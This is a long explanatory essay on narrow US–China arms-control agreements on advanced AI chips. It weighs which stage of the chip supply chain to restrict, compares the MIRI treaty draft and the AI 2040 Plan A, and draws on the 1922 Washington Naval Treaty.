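# Targeted arms control for critical technologies: designing and judging narrow agreements on advanced chips

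## What a targeted technology agreement is

Arms control is cooperation between rival states over the weapons and military preparations they aim at each other. Its best-known examples are nuclear treaties, but it can cover any technology that could shift the military balance, including technologies that are not weapons. A targeted agreement restricts one defined technology, component or activity and leaves the rest of the field unrestricted. For instance, the United States and China might agree to a cap on advanced AI chips but keep competing over AI models, ordinary chips and everything else. As of December 2026, they have not agreed to any such cap.

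The case for narrow agreements is partly practical. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024) thought it highly unlikely that one agreement could cover technologies ranging from AI to hypersonic weapons. Péczeli, who works at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expects measures that fit a particular technology, application or effect.

### Cooperation between potential enemies

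Most writers still use the definition in *Strategy and Arms Control*, a short 1961 book by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They saw the essence of arms control in "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies", a line that Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. In a passage that Michael Krepon reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they named three interests that enemies can share, which became the field's classic aims: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, and to reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it.

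Arms control does not require fewer weapons. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, wanted each side's retaliatory force to become "less in need of striking quickly to avoid its own destruction", and noted that this need not involve disarmament in the literal sense. A year later, in *The Future of Arms Control*, he called it unclear whether the level of armament would fall. An agreement on chips could likewise succeed without taking any chips out of service, if it made each side's stock less alarming to the other.

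Jervis, a political scientist, stresses how strong Schelling and Halperin's original claim was. Many cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow had some common interests, but Schelling and Halperin found one in military policy itself, where most people saw pure conflict. They could do so because nuclear weapons had made it possible for both sides to lose. AI may not fit this pattern. A government that expects the AI race to end with one permanent winner will see little common interest in a ceiling on chips. The argument for cooperation can persuade that government only if it also believes both sides could lose, for instance through an AI system that neither can control or a war over who builds it first.

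Two of the rival definitions of arms control that Krepon gathered for Arms Control Wonk suit chips fairly well. Robert Bowie counted any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability "or potential", which surely includes AI chips even though they are not weapons. Donald Brennan wanted arms control to remove more danger than its own measures introduce. A chip agreement would have to pass that test too, because inspectors inside a data centre would see commercially and militarily sensitive information.

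### Limits, supplier controls and confidence-building

People use "arms control" for several arrangements that work differently. One is the reciprocal limit, a restriction that rivals accept on their own holdings, production or activities. For example, New START, which expired in February 2026, capped the nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Each country accepted the limit in exchange for the other doing the same.

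In a supplier agreement, producing states agree to restrict sales to others, whose consent they don't need. In the 1970s the United States and Britain agreed to restrict the flow of high-end computers to the Eastern Bloc, though they disagreed about low-end machines (Rand, *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies*, 2023). US controls on chip exports to China since 2022 are of the same kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Belfield's description of them as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

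A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability. For example, Péczeli suggests a system for notifying other states of missile tests and space launches, so that preparations for a test during a crisis are not mistaken for preparations for an attack.

Péczeli groups export controls and confidence-building measures together as "informal arms control". That is defensible as an inventory of tools, but it obscures whether the other side must consent, which matters when judging a proposal. A supplier agreement can take effect over the target's objections, but the target is likely to work around it. A reciprocal limit requires the rival's consent, so it has to offer the rival something. A hotline also requires consent, but the rival gives up little by agreeing to one, and an announced "AI arms control"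 agreement that contains only a hotline sets no limits.

How formal to make an agreement is a separate choice. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), Schelling and Halperin's reasoning covered both legally binding agreements and looser cooperative measures. Péczeli writes that binding agreements allow better enforcement and verification, while informal ones are quick, inexpensive and flexible but easy for states to drop. Two governments could set a ceiling on chips with either kind of agreement.

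### What "stabilising competition" can mean

Advocates of targeted agreements often promise to stabilise a competition without ending it. The phrase is vague enough to need unpacking.

One meaning is less fear that the rival will suddenly pull ahead. Rand argues that a clear lead in advanced computing could speed up arms racing and make crises more likely to escalate, and that perceptions matter almost as much as the lead itself, because no state can verify the quality of another's AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model around this fear. In that model, two countries can sustain a mutual pause in AI development only while each could still answer a breakout, meaning a move by one party, secret or open, to exceed the agreed limit and gain an advantage before others respond. The response window is the time a compliant party has to detect a breakout and act before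 it becomes decisive. An agreement that keeps this window long reduces the fear, even if it doesn't change who is ahead.

Stability can also mean less incentive to strike first. Schelling called the danger "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and Jervis explains how it works. If attacking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, even a peaceful state has reason to attack, because it expects to be attacked if it doesn't. Rand describes two ways computing could increase this danger. Better data analysis might help a state find and target the mobile missile launchers its rival relies on for retaliation, and faster systems leave people less time to decide. Rand concedes that it is still unclear how far data analysis can expose such launchers, though the belief that it can may itself be destabilising. AI projects could also become targets. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal by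 Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI. A limit that kept both sides well short of such a bid would remove the reason for sabotage.

A ceiling on AI chips would also reduce spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts component spending by the four leading US designers of AI chips at $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. In Gan's model, lower development costs are part of what each country gains from restraint. However, the saving is less clear than it was for missiles, which earned no revenue. Companies buy AI chips largely to serve customers, so a ceiling would reduce their income as well as their spending.

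A state may also want things that stability makes harder to get. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, cites a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis and at about the time of the arms-control book. In it, Schelling recommended planning for nuclear use as a form of bargaining, to raise the risk for the Soviet Union. The United States had commitments well beyond its own survival, including West Berlin, and wanted effective threats to protect them. Gavin, a historian, concludes that American policy pursued both stability and coercion, although the two were often at odds. Washington and Beijing may also want to pursue both with chips, since an advantage in computing is useful for pressure as well as for safety.

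### Locking in an advantage

States also compete through arms control, though the language of cooperation tends to obscure this. Péczeli writes that great powers have often used it to codify their advantages. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, Moscow, usually behind in military technology, often called for bans on new weapons or the abolition of weapons it did not yet have, while Washington, often ahead, preferred to freeze the status quo. Because the United States leads in chips, a freeze on them today would suit it too, and Chinese negotiators would recognize this.

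That motive does not discredit an agreement, but it means someone has to explain what the side that is behind would get. Péczeli thinks states judge this by their long-term capacity to compete. Russia and China have shown that they can expand their nuclear forces quickly, while the United States has a marked advantage in manufacturing advanced semiconductors, so there may be something to trade. That description of the American advantage needs correcting, though, because much of the manufacturing takes place in other countries.

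### From a design to a data centre

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. They measure it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. Nearly all frontier compute comes from specialised chips, and few industrial products have such a concentrated supply chain.

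The leading chip designers outside China are the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which send their designs to a contract manufacturer. The manufacturer prints the circuits on silicon discs, called wafers, by projecting patterns of light onto them. The finest features require EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, its current main model processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for an earlier model, and customers had already run more than 400,000 wafers on the next generation of machines.

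The manufacturer is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies and feed them data at high speed. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce HBM at scale. Epoch AI found that memory grew from about half of component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, as designers packed more of it into each chip.

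Packaging, which joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, happens about eight weeks before shipment. It requires denser connections than ordinary packaging can provide, and TSMC dominates the method that provides them, known as CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, the four American designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, because phones and PCs use advanced logic too. Packaging was the bottleneck until early 2025, when memory replaced it. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

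Finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work together. Because chip models differ, analysts often convert a stock into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to give an unconverted count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million trace to a known company and 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller firms or unidentified owners, so China's real share could be higher than the roughly 6% in this count. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring production is feasible because the supply chain is narrow, with only a handful of plants to watch.

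China is trying to build the chip supply chain at home. The United States has barred it from buying EUV machines, so Chinese manufacturers use an older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, and expose the same layer several times to get finer patterns. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces an advanced phone processor this way. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) forecasts that too few data-centre chips, which are much larger, would work for the process to be viable. That forecast is about yield, however, and a state willing to pay can tolerate low yields for a long time.

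China is also making slow progress on the machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that China has begun mass-producing its own DUV tools, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen could generate the right light but had produced no working chips by December 2025. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but sources cited by Asia Times thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026, Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* reported new Chinese claims with scepticism. If these dates are roughly right, an agreement that depends on ASML's monopoly can last for some years, but probably not for decades.

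### Why both governments treat chips as strategic

Chips go into phones, cars, power grids and AI systems, and officials in both countries consider control over advanced chip design and production a national security priority (World Economic Forum, 2025). The US export rules aim to constrain the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls chips and chipmaking tools chokepoints because a state that controls a small part of the supply chain can hold up all of it.

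Beijing is exposed to the same chokepoints, and self-sufficiency in semiconductors is one of President Xi Jinping's highest priorities. In keeping with that priority, China bought a record $49.5 billion of chip-factory equipment in 2024, and Tom's Hardware reports that more than 3,000 researchers work on its EUV programme. The pattern resembles Jervis's security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Washington restricts chips to protect its lead, and Beijing responds by building its own chipmaking machines, which weaken the restrictions if they work.

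Arms controllers are also drawn to chips because chips are physical objects. Rand points out that inspectors can test hardware and negotiators can define it in an agreement, while software has no physical form to track.

The order of decisions in designing an agreement matters because each one narrows the next. The designer first chooses what to restrict, which might be finished chips, the memory inside them, the machines that print them or the largest training runs. The next choice is between limits that both rivals accept and controls that suppliers impose. Either one needs a numerical threshold and a rule for revising it as chips improve. The threshold is of little use unless the other side can check compliance, whether through inspectors or through national technical means, a state's own satellites and other sensors. Even a verifiable limit will fail if one government gains more from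 cheating than from complying, so the designer needs to work out those incentives, and the response to a breakout, before anyone signs. The opening offer is the last decision in this sequence, but diplomats may have to start from it, since Péczeli expects agreements to be easiest where states have already decided not to pursue a capability.

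## Deciding what to restrict

An agreement could restrict any of several stages between the factory that builds chipmaking machines and the weapon that runs a trained model. The early stages are easy to monitor because they involve large objects with few owners, but a rule there also affects phones, cars and every other product with an advanced chip. Rules on later stages target something closer to what governments fear, but are much easier to evade.

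### From chipmaking machines to weapons

A rule on machines could forbid the parties to build, buy or operate more than an agreed number of EUV tools. It would not cover chips already in data centres or chips that older tools can print, so it would take years to have much effect. China is already working on two substitutes for the restricted tools, older DUV tools and machines of its own. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that US controls also give toolmakers a financial reason to redesign their equipment without American technology, so that they can sell it to China.

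A cap on fabrication capacity would limit the number of advanced plants or the wafers they process. According to the notes to *Article VI* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published on the website If Anyone Builds It, most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. But AI chips take up only a small share of advanced logic production, so a state could comply with a wafer cap and still produce several times more AI dies by making fewer phone chips. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are better targets in this respect because most of the supply already goes into AI chips. Designers could respond with chips that need less of either, though those chips would be somewhat slower.

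Export controls act at the point of sale. The US rules of October 2022 restrict sales of high-end AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes extending this approach through a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny advanced chips to any state without certified AI regulation. Export controls do not cover chips that the buyer already owns, makes at home or rents in a foreign data centre, and some buyers will smuggle. They also do not limit how many chips the selling country installs, so the US rules do not restrict the American stock, which is larger than China's.

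A ceiling on installed chips covers both stocks, wherever the chips came from, but doesn't restrict how their owners use them. A state could try to evade it by hiding chips or renting capacity in a third country, so the agreement would have to count chips by who controls them as well as by location. Better software is a more worrying substitute for chips than linking ordinary computers. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports an estimate that training one frontier model on linked ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary computers.

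That is even more true of a rule on large training runs, which would forbid anyone to train a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP. Companies could still buy chips and run their existing models. Lamberth and Scharre consider training the most effective stage for controlling access through compute, because the largest models need thousands of specialised chips for weeks, while using a finished model generally takes far less. But training needs less compute as algorithms improve. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If frontier models followed the same curve, a model that takes the legal maximum to train today would take a sixteenth of it in three years. A training rule also wouldn't stop a state from using its spare chips to run more copies of a permitted model,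 whereas a ceiling on installed chips would limit this.

Finally, governments could restrict particular military uses, such as AI in nuclear command or in small armed drones. This approach is attractive because it leaves commerce entirely free, but the banned item is often software, which a state can update after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting something visible instead. For example, a ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on only those that use AI. Nuclear command has no equivalent, because outsiders can't see what role AI plays in it.

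### What makes a good object of control

A restriction changes nothing unless the capability that governments fear depends on the restricted object. Switching to a substitute has to be slow or expensive enough for the other side to notice. Outsiders need to be able to count the object, few governments should control it, and both economies have to be willing to bear the civilian loss. AI chips do well on most of these criteria but badly on civilian loss.

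Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states control some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain why civilian use makes control difficult. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, meaning how far the technology reaches into the civilian economy and the armed forces. The deeper it reaches, the more unrelated secrets a close inspection exposes.

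The two variables interact. If military versions look different from civilian ones, satellites may be enough to verify compliance, and integration hardly matters. If they look the same but sit in a few isolated facilities, inspectors can examine those facilities thoroughly without learning much else. Cooperation is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because an inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals more than either government will tolerate. Lamberth and Scharre quote Andrew Coe and Vaynman on this dilemma, in which the transparency that reassures one side may also show it where the other is vulnerable.

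AI falls into this worst case, and so do AI chips if the rule depends on their use. The same chip in the same building could run a chatbot or software for planning missile strikes. A designer can avoid this problem by limiting the technology regardless of its purpose. Lamberth and Scharre note that some Cold War treaties did this, limiting or banning whole classes of missiles because a ban on only nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. The parties had to give up some conventional missiles as a result. A similar ceiling on chips would spare inspectors from determining how each chip is used, but it would also restrict civilian computing. Whether that is a good trade depends largely on how high the ceiling is.

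Lamberth and Scharre ask more broadly why arms control succeeds or fails, and answer that it depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", which for them includes destabilising international politics as well as causing needless suffering. States gave up bullets that leave glass shards in the body, which were cruel and offered no special advantage. Nuclear weapons are far worse than chemical weapons, but only chemical weapons have become largely taboo, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to limit AI chips, which both governments consider extremely valuable.

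Feasibility has four parts in their account: clarity about what the rule covers, each state's ability to comply, its ability to verify that others comply, and the number of countries that must take part. The history of poison gas shows how clarity can fail. Before the First World War, states outlawed gas released from projectiles, so the German army was technically allowed to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A rule that names one feature of a chip invites similar workarounds. States can also break an agreement by accident. Britain and Germany began the Second World War with some restraint about bombing cities, but it collapsed after German bombers strayed off target and hit central London in August 1940. Governments might similarly lose track of chips that their own companies resell or lease abroad.

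The main advantage of chips as a target for restrictions is that an agreement needs few countries, since a handful of governments have jurisdiction over nearly the whole supply chain. Timing also matters. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states have found it easier to ban some weapons, such as blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed, before their armed forces came to rely on them. It is probably too late to restrict AI chips that early, but perhaps not quantum computers.

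The table applies both frameworks to five candidates. The ratings are judgements, and some could change quickly.

| Candidate | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Desirability of a limit | Feasibility of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No | Deep and growing | Mixed: both sides fear the rival's stock and prize their own | Fair for a count, poor for a rule about use |
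| EUV machines | No, but a count doesn't require it | Few machines, though much of advanced electronics depends on them | Low for China, which wants the machines it lacks | High while ASML is the only supplier |
| Quantum computers | Hardly: the same machine might model molecules or break codes | Shallow so far | Uncertain, since states can also protect themselves with new encryption | Fair: few builders, but performance is hard to define |
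| DNA synthesis | Only by examining the sequence and the customer | Deep in biology and medicine | High for dangerous sequences, low for the technology | Poor for a cap, better for screening orders |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests | Yes | Very low | High: the debris threatens everyone's satellites | High: other states can see a test and its debris |

Anti-satellite tests are the best candidate for restriction, and Lamberth and Scharre mention that the Cold War superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons even without a formal agreement. However, a test ban leaves existing interceptors in place. EUV machines are easy to control, but China has little interest in a mutual limit on them, so they suit an agreement among suppliers much better than a bargain with Beijing. Installed chips are harder to control, but both sides have them and could give something up.

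### Broad designs and a chips-only agreement

Two published proposals would restrict much more than chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a complete treaty for their employer, MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want nobody to build it until somebody knows how to do so safely, which they think might take decades.

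The proposed treaty covers more than chips. Its parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a small amount of hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025. They would also ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, lower than what DeepSeek-R1 used, and require approval for runs in a range below that limit. The treaty would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or might undermine verification, and interviews and whistleblowers would help catch offenders. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the parties would disrupt those countries' projects.

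Each of these additions blocks a way around a narrower agreement. The research ban is there because algorithms would keep improving under a training limit. Enforcement is worldwide because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with less demanding measures.

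The other proposal is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* presents its main scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, the plan would slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Without the slowdown, the scenario has it arriving in 2030.

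Plan A begins with chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate existing ones. They would then move all these chips into licensed data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training models under a capability limit that the two governments would raise together until a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as able as the best human experts.

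Plan A adds many other measures to this. The United States and China would "let each other see all the AI research", as *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan. After 2030 they would stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They would also limit growth in robots and compute to a factor of four a year. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage that allows the United States 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, nearly all US data centres would be in Mongolia and China's would be in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular "continue" messages from the other side. Either government could then destroy or switch off its rival's compute if the deal broke down.

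Plan A allows compute to grow fourfold a year and relies on the two governments being able to see the chips and stop them. It favors progress from larger training runs, which governments can monitor, over progress from algorithms, which spread.

A chips-only agreement would keep the core that the two proposals share: a register of existing chips, monitoring of chip factories, and a ban on large clusters outside the register. It would add a cap on each country's stock of chips. It would drop MIRI's research ban and worldwide coercion, and Plan A's compulsory openness, robot caps, open-weight ban and data centres abroad. It would also drop both proposals' training rules, unless the parties chose to limit training instead of hardware.

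Much of what a narrow agreement leaves out is what negotiators would find hardest to settle. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects the robot cap to be the most difficult. A per-capita limit would reduce China's lead in robots, the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has, and the two would argue about what counts as a robot. The review recommends leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two. It also expects the openness rules to antagonise AI companies, which would lose market share, and to make Washington uneasy about losing some of its ability to dominate. It doubts that a research ban could slow research tenfold without massive surveillance, partly because the line between legitimate and forbidden work would be unclear.

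The chip rules place a lighter burden on most people. Alexander compares them to the American rules for Xanax and other controlled drugs, under which factories and their customers register and accept inspections while everyone else is largely unaffected. Plan A would not require a licence for a laptop, but it leaves open taxing or redesigning consumer hardware if production looked likely to reach about twice its present level.

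*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for explaining in detail how governments would see all the compute but including no procedure for deciding what to allow. A ceiling would also help with this, because it settles at least the first such decision in the agreement's text, before anyone signs. The decision would still be hard. The argument about robots would return for chips with the advantages reversed, since a limit per person would favour China and a limit based on present holdings would favour the United States.

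The narrow design is also safer in one respect. Forethought's article discusses the compute that would accumulate during a long slowdown and then feed a much faster race if the deal collapsed. Plan A needs data centres in Mongolia and Canada because it lets that stockpile grow. A low ceiling keeps the stockpile small, so the two governments could leave their data centres at home.

The largest gap in a chips-only agreement is that it would not prevent progress in algorithms, and people who have thought hard about this gap disagree on its size. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, favoured heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms develop, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce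 superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless.

If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every nine months, as it did on ImageNet, it would fall about a millionfold in 15 years, and no plausible ceiling on compute would still matter. But a third participant said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. If a ceiling prevented all of that progress, the compute needed would halve only every seven and a half years. It would then fall fourfold over the same period, and the ceiling would remain useful. Both assumptions are extreme. The ImageNet figure comes from small models in an earlier period, and the 90% is one person's assertion. Still, the value of a chips-only agreement depends more on how much a ceiling would slow algorithmic progress than on any detail of the agreement's drafting.

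The agreement would also leave existing models in circulation and would not require anyone to test new models for safety. Either party could use every permitted chip for weapons. Third countries could build up their own chip stocks unless the suppliers refused to sell to them.

The AI Futures Project would consider an agreement with these gaps second best, but *Additional research for Plan A* invites work on plans that are less desirable and may be easier to carry out. Others think even a limit on chips is too ambitious. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to exchange technical advice on matters such as cybersecurity and the misuse of AI to make weapons. They would avoid anything resembling arms control and leave export controls out of the talks. Such talks would be much easier to hold, but they would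 not restrict anything.

### Can governments cap a general-purpose technology?

Some critics reject all of these options. They argue that arms control limits things that can be counted, such as warheads and ships, while AI is a general capability used throughout the economy, so capping it is a category error. Lamberth and Scharre, who are open to some controls, illustrate the difficulty by comparing AI to electricity, and a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". The definition of AI is also unclear, whereas soldiers could agree on what gas was.

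The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, argues that regulation, especially of the kind China proposes, will do little to tame the rivalry and will hurt the United States more than China (NIPP 2026). It says China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations. If that is right, it matters most for rules on research or military use, where violations are easy to hide. A ceiling on objects that foreigners can count depends less on China's good faith, but someone must still be willing to respond if the count exceeds it.

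The usual reply to the category error is that a government can't measure how much AI its rival has, but it can estimate how many H100-equivalents the rival has installed, because each chip was made in a factory and draws power in a building. Lamberth and Scharre accept this much, and add that the control can still work if some chips are smuggled, since a few are no use to someone who needs thousands.

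History also weakens the objection, because it shows that a technology can be general while some of the things made with it are specific enough to regulate. States that tried to control industrial-age weapons had no difficulty defining a submarine, and they did not try to restrict the internal combustion engine. Their rules failed for other reasons. Maritime law, for example, required a submarine to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack by even a lightly armed ship.

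The parallel is limited, however, because an AI chip is more like the engine than the submarine. The same processors work on drug design, customer service and missile guidance, so a ceiling on them restricts all three. The critics' point about definition therefore applies to economic cost as well. That cost was small when Lamberth and Scharre wrote, around the time of GPT-4, when US controls affected an estimated 1% of China's chip market. They expected that share to grow as the most advanced chips of the time became ordinary, and a fixed ceiling would likewise restrict more of the economy over time.

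Counting chips is also an imperfect way to measure what each side fears. Two countries with equal stocks could have very unequal AI capabilities if one had better researchers or had stolen the other's model. Theft is the harder problem because it gives the thief a trained model without the chips needed to train it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that chip controls may need to be paired with export controls on powerful trained models, which would add one item to a narrow agreement without making it as broad as MIRI's treaty. A ceiling on chips would still have some effect on a thief, who needs chips to run many copies of the stolen model.

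The reply won't hold forever, either. Alexander points out that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Until then, chips are a fair proxy for the AI that needs the most compute. How long that lasts depends on the same disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

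## Reciprocal limits: what treaties on warships, missile defences and missiles show

After choosing what to restrict, such as installed chips, the designer of an agreement has to decide who will accept the restriction. One option is a reciprocal limit, which all parties accept. Much of the evidence on how such limits work comes from three targeted treaties. In 1922 five naval powers capped their battleships. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their defences against long-range missiles, and in 1987 they gave up a whole class of missile. The treaties lasted about 13, 30 and 31 years respectively, and none is still in force.

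The history of arms control treaties is easy to misuse. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the agreements of 1919 to 1939 offer "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance". These treaties are therefore a safer guide to narrow questions, such as how a treaty's unit of measurement affects ship design, than to whether arms control works.

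### The Washington Naval Treaty (1922)

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had battleship programmes that they did not want to pay for. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considers cost at least as strong a motive for the naval treaties as the desire for peace. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, writes that Britain and Japan feared what American shipyards could build more than the existing American fleet. Japan's navy had called 70% of American tonnage its absolute minimum, but it settled for 60% because it expected to do worse in an open race.

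The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) names every capital ship that each country could keep and caps the total tonnage of their eventual replacements. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate totals. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons, and new ones could not carry guns of more than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many a navy could build.

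| Power | Capital ships kept (tons) | Cap on their replacements (tons) | Cap on carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The fleets did not match the 5:5:3 ratio at the start. Britain began above its cap and Japan slightly below, and a year-by-year schedule of scrapping and replacement was to bring them into line by 1942. Britain kept the *Hood*, although at 41,200 tons it was far over the limit for a new ship. Negotiators on chips would also start from unequal stocks, and they could agree on a list of what each side may keep, with retirement dates.

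The unit was standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Because fuel didn't count, a navy that had to cross oceans did not have to give up guns or armour for range. Ships already in service kept their old national ratings, so the negotiators did not have to argue over each one.

The treaty also paused construction. With some exceptions, no signatory could start a capital ship until November 1931, and after that only to replace ships reaching 20 years of age. The United States could finish two ships already under construction, Britain could build two new ones, and France and Italy could each start again in 1927. The London treaty of 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the pause through 1936. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the capital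 ships given up under the Washington treaty at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. Many of these were old or unfinished, but the unfinished ones would have been among the most powerful afloat.

Governments promised to tell each other when they started and finished each replacement ship, and to report its displacement, length, beam and draught, but foreign inspectors had no right to enter shipyards. Within six months, a government had to remove a condemned ship's guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, along with either its side armour or its engines. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

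This was enough for counting battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but it was a poor check on weight. President Coolidge told Congress in February 1927 that the signatories had fulfilled their obligations faithfully, in a message reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, judges that several of them later violated the treaty, some only in spirit and some fully. Japan's *Myōkō* and Italy's *Zara* cruisers, for instance, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more. A foreign naval architect who knew a ship's dimensions could estimate its weight, though hardly well enough to prove an excess of that size.

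The drafters of the limit on smaller warships seem not to have foreseen how it would change shipbuilding. Before 1922 navies had been building light cruisers with 6-inch guns, but afterwards they built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) describes this ship as a hybrid, too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to survive against battleships. Nothing in the war experience of the European navies justified it. Navies wanted it because it was the most powerful ship allowed in its class and because others had it. They then had to rethink their carriers and destroyers in response, so the treaty raised spending on several other kinds of ship, although it was meant to save money.

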